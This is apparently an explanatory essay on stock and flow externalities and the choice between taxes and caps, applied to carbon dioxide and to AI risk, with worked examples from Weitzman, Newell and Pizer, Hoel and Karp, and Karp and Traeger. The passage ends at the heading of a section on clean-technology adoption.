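# Stock and flow externalities in AI risk: what accumulates, and what that means for taxes and caps

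## Stocks, flows, taxes and caps: the basic ideas

An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who have no say in it and receive no payment for it. In the textbook example, a factory saves money by venting smoke that makes its neighbours cough. Economists distinguish stock externalities, where the harm comes from what has accumulated over the years, from flow externalities, where the harm comes from current activity and ends soon after the activity does.

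The risk from AI can also come from a stock or a flow. It may grow because something has accumulated, such as chips, published models or knowledge of how to build better ones, or because more systems are being trained or used. The distinction matters to regulators because stopping an activity does not remove a stock that already exists. It also matters because regulators usually have to choose between taxing an activity and capping it. The better choice depends on how harm rises with the quantity they control, which depends on whether the harm comes from a stock or a flow.

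### What piles up and what passes

Smoke from wood stoves can fill a valley on a still winter evening, but wind and rain clear it within days, so last winter's fires don't affect the air people breathe this winter. Carbon dioxide lasts much longer. The legal scholar Shi-Ling Hsu, in *Prices versus quantities*, gives it a residence time in the atmosphere of more than a century, so the air still holds gas from coal burnt generations ago.

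The decay rate puts a number on this difference. It is the share of a stock that disappears each year, and it runs from 0 (a pure stock, which never shrinks by itself) to 1 (a pure flow, of which nothing survives into the next year). If $\delta$ is the decay rate, $E_t$ the amount added in year $t$ and $S_t$ the stock at the end of that year, then

$$S_t = (1-\delta)\,S_{t-1} + E_t.$$

If a factory releases 10 tons of a substance every year and the decay rate is 1, the stock is 10 tons in any year. If the decay rate is 0, the stock grows by 10 tons a year and reaches 500 tons after 50 years. Most substances have a decay rate between 0 and 1, and their stock levels off when annual losses match annual additions. That level is annual emissions divided by the decay rate, $E/\delta$. With a decay rate of 0.02 it is also 500 tons, but the stock approaches it slowly, reaching about 434 tons after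 100 years. If the factory then closes, about half of that stock will remain 34 years later.

The year in this definition is a convention. Smoke that clears in a week is a pure flow when measured yearly but a stock when measured hourly. For regulation, the relevant interval is roughly the time between rule revisions, so anything that hardly decays within that interval counts as a stock.

### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

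In 1920 the economist A. C. Pigou proposed a tax, or price instrument, under which governments charge polluters for each unit they emit at a rate equal to its marginal damage, meaning the extra harm that one more unit does. In 1968 John Dales proposed the main alternative, a cap, or quantity instrument, under which the government sets a total, issues permits that add up to it, and lets polluters trade them. Hsu stresses how much the two have in common. Both put a price on every unit of pollution, and both shift the cuts to the firms that can make them most cheaply, because those firms will cut before they pay the tax or buy a permit.

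With full information, the choice between a tax and a cap makes no difference. Suppose firms eliminate their pollution one unit at a time, cheapest units first, so the marginal cost of control (the cost of giving up or cleaning up one more unit) rises as they go. Suppose also that when this cost reaches 10, the marginal damage of the remaining pollution is 10 too. Eliminating more would cost more than it saved. A tax of 10 per unit brings firms to this point, since they will control every unit that costs less than 10 and pay the tax on the rest. A cap at that level of pollution has the same effect, and permits will trade at 10.

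Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) starts from this equivalence. Weitzman noted that economists tend to have a vague preference for prices, while everyone else tends to prefer direct limits, and that theory gives little support to either preference. He reasoned that any advantage of one instrument over the other must come from something the regulator does not know.

The regulator often does not know the cost of control. Weitzman pointed out that even the engineers closest to production cannot say beforehand exactly what the cheapest way of reaching a given target will be. The regulator has to set a tax or a cap before firms discover their costs and respond, and then keep it until the next revision. If regulators could revise their orders continually and firms responded at once, this would not be a problem. Weitzman later explained in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and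 Borrowing* (2018) that a fixed price, such as a tax, stabilises marginal cost but lets the total quantity vary, whereas a fixed quantity, such as a cap, stabilises the total but lets the price vary.

Economic activity slumped during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. Carbon dioxide emissions fell by 6.6 percent in the United States and 7.2 percent in the European Union, and firms could keep emissions low at very little cost. In a group of north-eastern American states that capped power plant emissions, the price of permits dropped by 30 percent between the June and September 2009 auctions. Hsu regards such a year as a missed opportunity under a cap, because once emissions are below the limit, firms have no reason to cut further, while a tax would still have rewarded every ton they avoided. Hsu also grants that in a boom, a cap constrains emissions more tightly and gives firms a stronger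 reason to innovate.

### Weitzman's rule

So the regulator will make a mistake either way, about the quantity under a tax and about the price under a cap. Weitzman worked out which mistake does less harm. His answer turns on two slopes. Let $c$ be the slope of the marginal cost of control, which is how much dearer each further unit of control is than the one before. Let $b$ be the slope of marginal damage, which is how much worse each further unit of pollution is than the one before. And let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the cost shock, the average squared gap between the marginal cost that the regulator expected and the one that firms turn out to face. For a flow, where harm depends only on the quantity in the current period,

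$$\text{advantage of a tax over a cap} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2c^2}\,(c-b).$$

The result is the expected gain to society from using the best tax instead of the best cap, counting both costs and damages. The tax is better if the result is positive, and the cap is better if it is negative.

Some invented numbers show where it comes from. Let the shock be +4 or −4 with equal odds, so the variance is 16, and let $c = 2$. As in the plan described above, marginal cost and marginal damage are both expected to be 10. Suppose control turns out to be expensive, with a marginal cost of 14 at the planned point. A cap still holds the firms to the plan. Under a tax of 10, they reduce control until their marginal cost falls to 10, which at a slope of 2 means two fewer units. Those units would have cost an average of 12 each, so the firms save 24.

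That saving comes with two extra units of pollution. If $b = 1$, marginal damage rises from 10 to 12 over those two units, an average of 11, so the total extra damage is 22 and the tax leaves society 2 better off than the cap would have. If $b = 3$, marginal damage rises from 10 to 16, an average of 13, so the total extra damage is 26 and the tax leaves society 2 worse off.

The result is the same when control costs less than expected. Marginal cost at the planned point is then 6, and the tax leads firms to control two units beyond the plan. The two extra units cost 16 and prevent damage worth 18 if $b = 1$ and 14 if $b = 3$, so the tax again does better than the cap by 2 in the first case and worse by 2 in the second. The formula gives the same values: $16/8 \times (2-1) = +2$ and $16/8 \times (2-3) = -2$.

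A flat damage curve favours a tax because the regulator knows how much harm each unit of pollution does without knowing how many units there will be. It can set the tax equal to that harm and leave firms, who know their own costs or soon will, to find the right quantity. When the damage curve is steep, the harm per unit depends on the quantity, and a modest overshoot does serious harm, so holding the quantity steady is worth some extra expense. Weitzman's example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would bring out an unpredictable number of planes, and too few would mean disaster, so it is better to order them, even if some of the airlines chosen could have used their planes more profitably. He also mentioned the point at which pollution makes a river just unfit for swimming, where one more unit matters far more than the units before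 or after it.

The slope of the cost curve also matters. If marginal cost is nearly flat, a small error in the tax causes an enormous swing in quantity, because many units cost almost the same to control and firms will control either all of them or none. If marginal cost is very steep, firms control about the same quantity under either instrument, so the choice hardly matters. Weitzman noticed that a tax can become arbitrarily worse than a quantity limit when either the damage curve is very steep or the cost curve is very flat, but arbitrarily better only in the rare case where both curves are nearly flat and the cost curve is still the steeper one. He thought planners who are unsure of the slopes would often prefer a quantity limit because it is better at avoiding very bad mistakes.

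More uncertainty about cost makes the tax's advantage or disadvantage larger but never changes its sign. Uncertainty about damage does not appear in the formula because it hurts the tax and the cap equally. That holds only if surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about damage. If control tends to prove expensive when pollution proves most harmful, a tax leads firms to cut pollution less when cutting matters most, which favors the cap. The derivation also treats both curves as straight lines near the planned point. A sudden jump in damage breaks that assumption, and Hsu notes that a quantity limit may be preferable for anyone who suspects a tipping point nearby.

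Regulators can combine a tax with a cap instead of choosing one. Weitzman noted in 2018 that a fixed price with a floor and a ceiling on the quantity does better than either a pure tax or a pure cap, because each is a special case of the combination. Permit schemes can also let firms bank unused permits for a later year. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* favours banking for stock pollutants but not for flow pollutants. A ton of a long-lived gas does much the same harm whether it is emitted this year or next, but a month of smoke released in one day is far worse than the same smoke spread over the month. Economists usually prefer to tax carbon dioxide for the same reason that timing matters little for a stock, since one year's emissions barely change a total that took generations to build.

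### A little AI vocabulary

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build or run AI. In practice it means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that keep them running, and people often count it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. A training run is the computation that produces a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to copy, the model is called open-weight. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write software.

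Training and inference draw on the same supply of chips. The economic model of AI regulation in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a company's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research that makes them less likely to cause harm, so more for one use means less for the others. The weights a training run produces remain after it ends, while inference lasts only as long as somebody is using the model.

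### Danger per month and danger per step

Smoke does a little harm every day, and that harm could in principle be added up. Much of the concern about advanced AI is instead about a single event, which Gan takes to be an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. The harm from any one month of activity is then a chance of catastrophe. Gan measures it with a hazard rate, which is the probability per month that the catastrophe occurs at a given moment, provided it has not already occurred. Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the later months add risk only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

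This danger can come from state risk or step risk, terms that go back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although some uses are older. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, explains state risk with asteroids: without any defence, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year in which it could. Step risk comes from moving into a new state, and how long the move takes does not generally matter. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), the step is the creation of the first artificial superintelligence, and risk spikes around it. Bostrom thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were small compared with the step risk of creating it. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, this was a big part of why he found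 fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

Economists who model AI regulation have since moved both ideas inside AI development. For Gan, state hazard is the danger that a model poses simply by existing at a certain level of capability, and it accrues for every month the model is there. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accrues for every gain in capability, so there are many small steps instead of one large one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) has the same pair in a formula. Leaving aside the protection that safety research provides, the hazard at any moment is

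$$h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F,$$

where $F$ is the capability of the most advanced system, $\dot F$ is the speed at which it is rising, $h(F)$ is the state hazard and $k(F)\,\dot F$ is the step hazard. Doubling the speed doubles the step hazard in each month but halves the number of months, so the step hazard of getting from one level to another stays the same.

Suppose that the current system carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month and that advancing to its successor carries a total step hazard of 0.06. That total is the same whether the advance takes three months, at 0.02 a month, or six months, at 0.01 a month. If state hazard stays at 0.01 a month until the successor arrives, it adds 0.03 over three months and 0.06 over six.

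## Carbon dioxide: why a long-lived stock favoured a tax

Weitzman's rule compares two slopes, which is simple for a flow because cost and damage both depend on the same year's quantity. With carbon dioxide, firms pay for a cut in the year they make it, but the harm depends on all the gas that has built up in the air. Newell and Pizer reworked the rule for this situation in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (1998, revised 2000, published in a journal 2003). Other economists had already found that climate models favoured a tax, but in Newell and Pizer's view none had clearly explained why, or when it would stop being true.

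### Damage from the stock, cost from the flow

The model uses the stock equation from the previous section, in which a share $\delta$ of the stock $S_t$ disappears each year. Newell and Pizer measure the stock from the level at which it does no harm, which for carbon dioxide is the pre-industrial level. Damage in a year is $\tfrac{b}{2}S_t^2$, so marginal damage is $bS_t$ and rises by $b$ with each ton added to the stock. The cost of control depends only on the year's emissions. Each further ton of cuts costs $c$ more than the one before, and a shock $\theta$ that the regulator cannot foresee raises or lowers the marginal cost of every ton by the same amount.

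The best tax and the best cap aim at the same expected emissions, so the comparison between them depends only on what happens when $\theta$ is not zero, not on how strict the policy should be. If control costs $\theta$ more per ton than expected, firms emit $\theta/c$ tons more than planned under a tax, while a cap holds emissions to the plan.

So far this is the same as for a flow. With a stock, however, $(1-\delta)\theta/c$ of those extra tons are still in the air a year later. After $u$ years, $(1-\delta)^u\theta/c$ of them remain, and they still do harm even if the surprise that caused them passed long ago.

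### What a deviation saves and what it costs

Suppose the tax is $p$. When control costs more than expected, firms control $\theta/c$ fewer tons, and those tons would have cost an average of $p + \theta/2$ each. The saving is $p\theta/c + \theta^2/(2c)$. The first term averages zero over good and bad years because $\theta$ does. The second term is positive in both, and its average is $\sigma^2/(2c)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shock.

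The harm works in a similar way. If the planned stock is $S^*$ and the deviation is $d$, then damage is

$$\tfrac{b}{2}(S^*+d)^2 = \tfrac{b}{2}S^{*2} + bS^*d + \tfrac{b}{2}d^2.$$

The middle term cancels out on average, but the last does not, because each ton does more harm than the one before, so an extra ton adds more harm than a missing ton prevents. Substituting the deviation that remains after $u$ years gives an average extra damage in that year of $\tfrac{b}{2}(1-\delta)^{2u}\sigma^2/c^2$.

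The regulator has to add up this damage over all future years. Two adjustments are necessary. Later damage counts for less, at a discount rate of $r$ a year, and the slope $b$ itself grows at a rate $g$, since a richer and more populous world has more to lose. The sum is $b\sigma^2/(2c^2)$ times the persistence factor,

$$\Omega_\delta = \sum_{u=0}^{\infty}\left[\frac{(1+g)(1-\delta)^2}{1+r}\right]^u = \frac{1+r}{(1+r)-(1+g)(1-\delta)^2}.$$

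A second multiplier is necessary if shocks in different years are related. Booms and slumps last for several years, so this year's deviation often comes on top of earlier deviations in the same direction. Newell and Pizer account for this with a correlation factor, $\Omega_\rho$, which is 1 if shocks are unrelated and grows as they become more persistent. Subtracting the extra damage from the saving gives

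$$\text{advantage of a tax over a cap} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2c^2}\left(c - b\,\Omega_\delta\,\Omega_\rho\right).$$

The tax is better if $c$ is greater than $b$ multiplied by both factors. If the decay rate is 1, then $(1-\delta)^2$ is zero and the persistence factor is 1. The correlation factor is also 1, because nothing remains of earlier deviations, so the formula becomes Weitzman's. If the decay rate is 0 and the damage slope does not grow, the persistence factor is $(1+r)/r$, which is 21 at a discount rate of 5 percent.

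Persistence alone can reverse the ranking of the tax and the cap. In the previous section's invented example, with $c = 2$, $b = 1$ and shocks of +4 or −4, the tax was better than the cap by 2. Now suppose that the slopes and shocks are the same, but only a tenth of the pollution disappears each year, the discount rate is 5 percent and the damage slope does not grow over time. A shock of +4 still leads firms to emit two extra units, but 1.8 of them remain after a year and 1.62 after two years. The part of the damage that does not cancel is 2 in the first year, 1.62 in the second and 1.31 in the third, and its discounted total over all years is 8.75. The part of the saving that does not cancel is still 4, so the tax is now worse than the cap by 4.75.

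### The figures for carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide lasts far longer than this invented pollutant, yet a tax on it is far better than a cap because its damage slope is tiny compared with its cost slope.

Newell and Pizer took the damage slope from a survey in which climate experts estimated the loss from 3°C of warming. The answers ranged from nothing to 21 percent of world output, with a median of 1.85 percent, or about \$546 billion a year at the time. Newell and Pizer associated that warming with 1.12 trillion tons of carbon above the pre-industrial level. Setting $\tfrac{b}{2}S^2$ equal to \$546 billion gives $b = 8.7\times10^{-13}$ dollars per ton squared. For the cost slope, they averaged ten economic models of a 10 percent cut in emissions, which gave $c = 1.6\times10^{-7}$.

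If firms cut emissions by another billion tons in a year, the cost of cutting the next ton rises by \$160, but another billion tons of carbon in the air raises the yearly harm from the next ton by less than a tenth of a cent.

The remaining inputs are a decay rate of 0.83 percent a year, a discount rate of 5 percent and growth in the damage slope of 2.5 percent. The persistence factor is then

$$\Omega_\delta = \frac{1.05}{1.05 - 1.025\times(0.9917)^2} \approx 25.$$

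This is more than the 21 of a stock that never decays, because growing damage more than makes up for the slow decay. Multiplying a tenth of a cent by 25 gives only about two cents, compared with \$160. Newell and Pizer calculated that the damage slope would have to be about 7,300 times steeper for a cap to do as well as a tax over a single year. The most pessimistic expert's estimate in the survey would make it about 11 times steeper.

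With the same inputs, the tax is worth about \$520 million more than the cap in the first year. Newell and Pizer put the typical cost shock at \$13 a ton, which under a tax moves emissions by about 80 million tons, or 1.6 percent of the year's total. Almost all of the tax's advantage is savings on the cost of cutting emissions, since by the formula, the extra damage from the less predictable stock is only about \$70,000.

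| Years the policy stays in place | Gain from using a tax instead of a cap | Gain as a multiple of what the cap achieves | How many times steeper damage must be for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$0.52 billion | 2.3 | 7,300 |
| 5 | \$4.6 billion | 3.5 | 2,000 |
| 10 | \$11 billion | 3.8 | 1,200 |
| 20 | \$21 billion | 2.7 | 680 |
| 40 | \$35 billion | 1.2 | 360 |

The gain is large compared with the value of the cap because the best policy under these inputs is very mild. It cuts emissions by 1.1 percent in the first year, less than a typical shock changes them, and the cap's net benefit is only \$225 million.

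That mildness also suggests that the sums in the table are too high. The formula assumes that firms always emit exactly as much as the cap allows. But the planned marginal cost in the first year is only about \$9 a ton, so a favourable shock of \$13 would take emissions below the cap without any effort, and firms would leave some permits unused. The actual cap would then waste less money than the formula implies. This reduces the tax's advantage but doesn't reverse it, because the cap still forces expensive cuts when control costs are high and gives firms no reason to make extra cuts when costs are low.

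Over longer periods, a cap comes closer to matching a tax. The damage slope rises by 2.5 percent a year, and the cost slope falls by 2.5 percent a year as technology makes deep cuts cheaper. Deviations from related shocks also accumulate. Newell and Pizer therefore expected that a cap would eventually be better, and that the efficient plan might be a tax now and a cap later. On their central inputs, though, a cap would not do better for more than a century.

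### Why persistence pulls both ways

In 1998 the air held about 170 billion tons more carbon than before industrialisation. People emitted about 7.8 billion tons a year, of which Newell and Pizer counted 5 billion, because the rest leaves the air quickly. The stock-to-flow ratio, the existing stock divided by one year's addition, was therefore 34.

That ratio is why the harm from one more ton looks nearly constant to a regulator choosing this year's policy. If the whole world had stopped emitting for a year, the excess carbon would have been about 3 percent lower. In the first year of Newell and Pizer's model, the lasting harm from one more ton is about \$9. Stopping all emissions that year would have reduced it by about 11 cents, while the marginal cost of control would have risen in a straight line from zero to \$800. A \$9 tax would therefore have been nearly right whatever quantity firms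 chose to emit.

A low decay rate therefore affects the choice in two ways. Each deviation lasts longer, which raises the persistence factor and favours a cap. The stock can also become very large compared with the flow, which flattens the damage curve within any one year and favours a tax. Under constant emissions, the stock can reach at most $1/\delta$ times the yearly flow, or about 120 times for carbon dioxide. In Newell and Pizer's calibration, the flattening matters far more, because the persistence factor multiplies the damage slope by only 25, while the two slopes differ by a factor of more than 180,000.

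These effects need not occur together. A substance that hardly decays has a high persistence factor from the start, but its stock takes decades of emissions to become large compared with the flow. While the stock is new or growing very fast, one year's addition can change the total a great deal. Deviations then last, but the damage curve is not flat over the range that a year's policy can affect.

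The discount rate matters too. At 2 percent instead of 5, the persistence factor for carbon dioxide would be about 85, and the damage slope would still have to be more than 2,000 times steeper for a tax and a cap to perform equally well. If the discount rate fell below about 0.8 percent while the damage slope kept growing at 2.5 percent, the sum would grow without limit, and any upward slope, however slight, would favour a cap. Newell and Pizer excluded such cases as unrealistic because they imply that the best long-run stock is zero. But they suggested that great concern for the distant future might explain why some people in the climate debate insisted on quantity limits.

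### When a cap would be better

The damage slope is the least certain input, so Newell and Pizer looked for a conclusion that did not depend on knowing it. They noticed that steeper damage makes a cap more attractive and also makes deeper cuts worthwhile, so anyone who prefers a cap because damage is steep should also want large cuts.

To find out how large, they tested 29,196 combinations of inputs for a 20-year policy. The discount rate, for example, ran from 2 to 7 percent, and the initial stock from zero to 40 times the yearly flow. They assumed that cost shocks never fade, the assumption most favourable to caps. For each combination they found the damage slope at which a tax and a cap do equally well, then calculated the best first-year cut if damage were that steep.

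Under Newell and Pizer's central estimate for carbon dioxide, a cap could be the efficient choice only if the best policy was to stop all emissions at once. For stocks in general, a cap could be efficient only if the best policy cut emissions by at least 40 percent, provided that the stock was at least 20 times the yearly flow and the slopes of damage and cost diverged by less than 10 percent a year. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that set binding limits for industrialised countries, would have lowered global emissions by about 5.5 percent. Newell and Pizer concluded that its rigid limits on quantities were ill-suited to such modest targets. The summary of the first version of *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* described the choice as one between permits that quickly stabilise the stock and fees that gradually slow its growth.

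This result depends on the stock being large compared with the flow and on the slopes diverging slowly. If the stock is small, a regulator can wait while it builds up, even if damage will eventually be steep. In that case, small cuts now don't show that damage is flat, and a mild cap may be sensible. If the slopes diverge quickly, a tax may be better in the early years and a cap much better in the later ones, so the two can tie over the whole period even though the best initial cuts are small. Newell and Pizer treated a stock-to-flow ratio of 20 as the natural mark of a stock problem and thought that economic growth would keep the divergence below 10 percent in the long run.

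A third exception is a threshold beyond which damage rises steeply, such as Newell and Pizer's example of polar ice melting and causing a large rise in sea level. A distant threshold matters less to today's choice because a deviation that happens now will have partly decayed by then, and the damage will be discounted. With the carbon dioxide figures, steep damage 50 years away counts for about 4 percent as much as the same steepness today, and steep damage five years away for about 72 percent. A tax can therefore still be suitable while the threshold is distant, but a cap is needed if it is near.

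Inferring from small cuts that marginal damage rises gently also depends on the model's assumption that marginal damage is a straight line through zero, so that a low level always comes with a gentle slope. Real marginal damage could be low today and rise steeply a little further on. Mild cuts would then be consistent with a cap being the better policy, and a regulator who inferred a gentle slope from them would be mistaken.

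### How often the regulator revises the policy

Newell and Pizer assume that the regulator sets the policy in advance and does not correct it when emissions turn out higher or lower than planned. Hoel and Karp (2001), working independently, examined how much this assumption matters in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*. They too found that a higher decay rate and a higher discount rate favour a tax, because both make deviations in the future stock less important. They also added a third factor, the length of the period during which the policy, the firms' response and the cost shock all stay the same.

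Longer periods favour a cap. Suppose firms emit one million tons a year more than planned. If the period is one year, the stock ends up one million tons too high. If the period is ten years, it ends up nearly ten million tons too high. The saving in control costs is ten times as large, but the extra damage depends on the square of the deviation and is about a hundred times as large. For periods that are short compared with the life of the pollutant, Hoel and Karp's condition for a tax to win is approximately

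$$\frac{b}{c} < \frac{r+2\delta}{h},$$

where $h$ is the length of the period in years. If the policy for all periods has to be settled at the start, doubling the period therefore halves the steepness of damage at which a cap takes over.

Hoel and Karp then let the regulator observe the stock and revise the tax at the start of each period. If firms emitted too much in the previous period, the regulator can raise the tax to bring the stock back towards the plan, so deviations no longer last as long as the gas does. Revising a cap has no such benefit, because the stock under a cap develops exactly as planned. The table gives the ratio of the damage slope to the cost slope above which a cap is better, for a discount rate of 3 percent and a decay rate of 0.5 percent.

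| Length of period | Tax path settled at the start | Tax revised every period |
|---|---|---|
| About five weeks (0.1 years) | 0.4004 | 50.35 |
| 1 year | 0.0404 | 0.535 |
| 10 years | 0.0044 | 0.00897 |
| 25 years | 0.0021 | 0.0028 |

The highest ratio that Hoel and Karp estimated for carbon dioxide was about 0.00002. They chose their inputs to favour a cap, using the lowest of their estimates for the cost slope and conservative rates of discounting and decay. Even so, with one-year periods, damage would have to be about 2,000 times steeper for a cap to beat a tax if the path were settled at the start, and about 27,000 times steeper if the regulator revised the tax every year. If each decision lasted ten years instead, with the path still settled at the start, damage would have to be 220 times steeper, which is still beyond any estimate they found.

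At the other extreme, as the period becomes very short, a tax is certain to be better, but its advantage over a cap shrinks to zero. This fits Weitzman's observation that the choice matters only because regulators cannot revise their orders continually.

### If the steepness of the cost curve is uncertain

Both models so far assume that a shock moves the whole cost line up or down without changing its slope. This keeps the algebra simple, but it also means that the choice between a tax and a cap does not depend on how much pollution has already accumulated, provided the slopes stay the same. Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty*, called such results an artefact of the assumption and tried the alternative, in which the regulator doesn't know how steeply costs rise.

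They measured damage by the share of world output that would be lost each year if carbon in the atmosphere doubled from its 1990 level of 800 billion tons. At a loss of 1 percent, which they considered conservative, and at 5 percent, which they considered high, the tax was better at every stock they tried, up to 2,000 billion tons. At 30 percent, which they called extremely high, the tax was still better for moderate stocks, but the cap was better between about 1,350 and 2,000 billion tons. When the stock is large and damage is steep, each ton does so much harm that guaranteeing a reduction matters more than keeping its cost low.

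This is consistent with the argument from the stock-to-flow ratio. That argument is about how much one year's emissions can change marginal damage, whereas Hoel and Karp kept the damage curve fixed and moved further up it. Their result does make the case for a tax less secure. With a shock that moves the whole cost line, the ratio of the slopes had to rise about a thousandfold to overturn the preference for a tax. With an uncertain slope, a thirtyfold rise was enough if the stock was also large. The stock would never get that large under the best policy, because severe damage would lead the regulator to hold it at around 900 billion tons, but it could if regulation were delayed.

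The tax's advantage over the cap depends heavily on how uncertain costs are. At the conservative damage estimate, with the cost factor ranging 20 percent either side of its expected value, the tax was worth about \$450 billion more than the cap over all future years. Tripling that range made the advantage nearly eight times as large. For carbon dioxide, the tax's ranking above the cap is therefore much better established than the size of the gain.

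All these calculations also depend on an assumption about how long a cost surprise lasts. In Newell and Pizer's central case, it fades by a fifth each year, so about a tenth is left after ten years. Hoel and Karp treated each period's shock as unrelated to the one before. They accepted that costs change over time, but a regulator can allow for changes that everybody sees, and they saw no compelling reason for firms' private knowledge to carry over from one period to the next. Neither assumption fits a new technology that cuts costs unexpectedly and permanently.

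## Carbon dioxide again: lasting cost shocks and the case for caps

Shocks to the cost of cutting emissions can be temporary or lasting. A recession or a mild winter makes it cheap to keep emissions low for a while, and then costs return to normal. But when engineers find a cheaper way to build solar panels or a more efficient way to train an AI model, costs stay lower because the knowledge remains. Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *The role of stocks and shocks concepts in the debate over price*, argued that the usual case for taxing a stock pollutant assumes temporary shocks, and that lasting ones favour a cap. Other economists, including Newell and Pizer, had already shown that lasting shocks strengthen the case for caps, but Parsons and Taschini thought few people had noticed. Their example was the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which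 treated the accumulation of greenhouse gases as an unambiguous reason to fix the price.

Parsons and Taschini first fixed the total that firms may emit over five years and asked how firms should spread it over the weeks. If control becomes more expensive for one week, firms should postpone cuts and make them up over all the remaining weeks. Early in the plan, the extra emissions that week offset more than 99 percent of the cost increase, so marginal cost barely moves, as under a tax. If control becomes more expensive permanently, no later week will be cheaper, so firms should keep emissions on schedule and marginal cost rises by the full amount, as under a cap.

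### A two-year example

Parsons and Taschini fixed the total in advance, so that model can't show whether it should change. Their second model includes damage that depends on the final stock, and it assumes that the pollutant doesn't decay and the discount rate is zero. The following example uses invented numbers to show how it works.

Suppose firms plan to emit 10 units in each of two years. Marginal cost is 10 at the planned point and has a slope of 2, as in the earlier examples. Marginal damage is 10 at the planned total of 20 units and changes by 1.5 with each unit. Then control unexpectedly becomes 4 cheaper per unit.

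Under a fixed tax of 10, firms control two more units a year for as long as the low cost lasts. If it lasts one year, the final stock is 18. The two extra units cost 16 to control, and since marginal damage falls from 10 to 7, they prevent damage of 17. A fixed cap leaves the stock at 20, so the tax is better by 1.

If the low cost is permanent, the final stock under the tax is 16. Controlling the four extra units costs 32 but prevents only 28 of damage, because marginal damage falls from 10 to 4. The tax is now worse than the cap by 4. The two differences between the tax and the cap are the same when control is unexpectedly expensive.

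The yearly slopes are 1.5 and 2 in both cases, so the tax would be better in both under Weitzman's rule. With a lasting shock, however, firms respond to the tax in the same direction every year, so the extra damage grows faster than the saving, as it does over Hoel and Karp's longer policy periods. Over $N$ years the tax is better only if $b < c/N$, where $c/N$ is the slope of the cost curve when firms spread a cut in the total over all the years. Parsons and Taschini concluded that a stock pollutant with lasting shocks is Weitzman's original problem on a longer scale. Whether a tax or a cap is better then depends on how steep the long-run cost and damage curves are, which they regarded as very uncertain for greenhouse gases.

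A fixed tax is easy to criticize, though, because a real regulator would notice the cheap technology and respond. In the last row of the table, the regulator observes the shock after the first year and then chooses the best emissions level for the second.

| | Low cost lasts one year | Low cost lasts for good |
|---|---|---|
| Final stock under a fixed tax | 18 | 16 |
| Final stock under a fixed cap | 20 | 20 |
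| Best final stock | 19.2 | 18.4 |
| Gain from a tax instead of a cap, policy fixed for both years | +1 | −4 |
| Gain from a tax instead of a cap, policy revised after one year | +2.3 | −1.1 |

Revision helps the tax in both columns, as Hoel and Karp would have predicted, but it doesn't rescue the tax when the shock lasts.

### Why a lasting innovation moves both curves

Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, explained why revising the tax does not remove the problem. They accepted that the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide hardly depends on that year's emissions, but argued that a lasting innovation also changes emissions in all later years. If abatement will be cheaper from now on, future emissions and the future stock will be lower, so a ton emitted today will do less harm. A lasting innovation therefore lowers both the cost and the benefit of control,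 and a tax set before the innovation is too high.

In the two-year example, the cost of control falls by 4. When the regulator sees this, it chooses 1.14 fewer units of emissions than planned for the second year. This lowers marginal damage at the end by 1.71, even if first-year emissions do not change, so the damage curve shifts 43 percent as much as the cost curve.

Let $\Delta$ be the fall in marginal cost and $\varphi\Delta$ the resulting fall in the lasting harm from a ton, meaning all its future damage, discounted. Let $c$ be the slope of marginal cost as before, and $\lambda$ the slope of lasting harm with respect to this period's emissions. Under a tax, firms emit $\Delta/c$ fewer tons than planned, and under a cap they emit what was planned. The best response lies in between, at $(1-\varphi)\Delta/(c+\lambda)$ fewer tons. The loss from either instrument grows with the square of its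 distance from that point, so the tax is better if the best response is more than half as large as the tax's, which gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{c} < 1 - 2\varphi.$$

If the damage curve does not shift, $\varphi$ is zero and this is Weitzman's rule. In the example, $\lambda/c$ is 0.43, well below 1, but because $\varphi$ is also 0.43, the tax is better only if $\lambda/c$ is below 0.14. If $\varphi$ is more than one half, the cap is better however gently damage rises with one year's emissions. A cap can therefore be better for carbon dioxide even though the stock is much larger than the yearly flow, because an innovation that lasts for decades changes decades of emissions.

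Slow adoption makes $\varphi$ larger. Suppose firms adopt only a share $\alpha$ of an innovation in the current policy period and the rest in the next. Today's cost of control falls only by the adopted part, while lasting harm falls by an amount that reflects full adoption later. Karp and Traeger's condition for their full model is

$$R < \frac{1}{\beta} - \frac{2\mu}{\alpha},$$

where $R$ is the ratio of the two slopes, $\beta$ is the discount factor for one period and $\mu$ measures how strongly lasting harm responds to the innovation. The $1/\beta$ appears because a ton begins to do harm one period after firms emit it. At one particular speed of adoption, the two curves shift by the same amount, the best level of emissions does not change, and an ordinary cap is perfect. If adoption is slower still, good news about technology is a reason to emit slightly more now, because cuts will soon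 be much cheaper.

### How fast firms adopt clean technology

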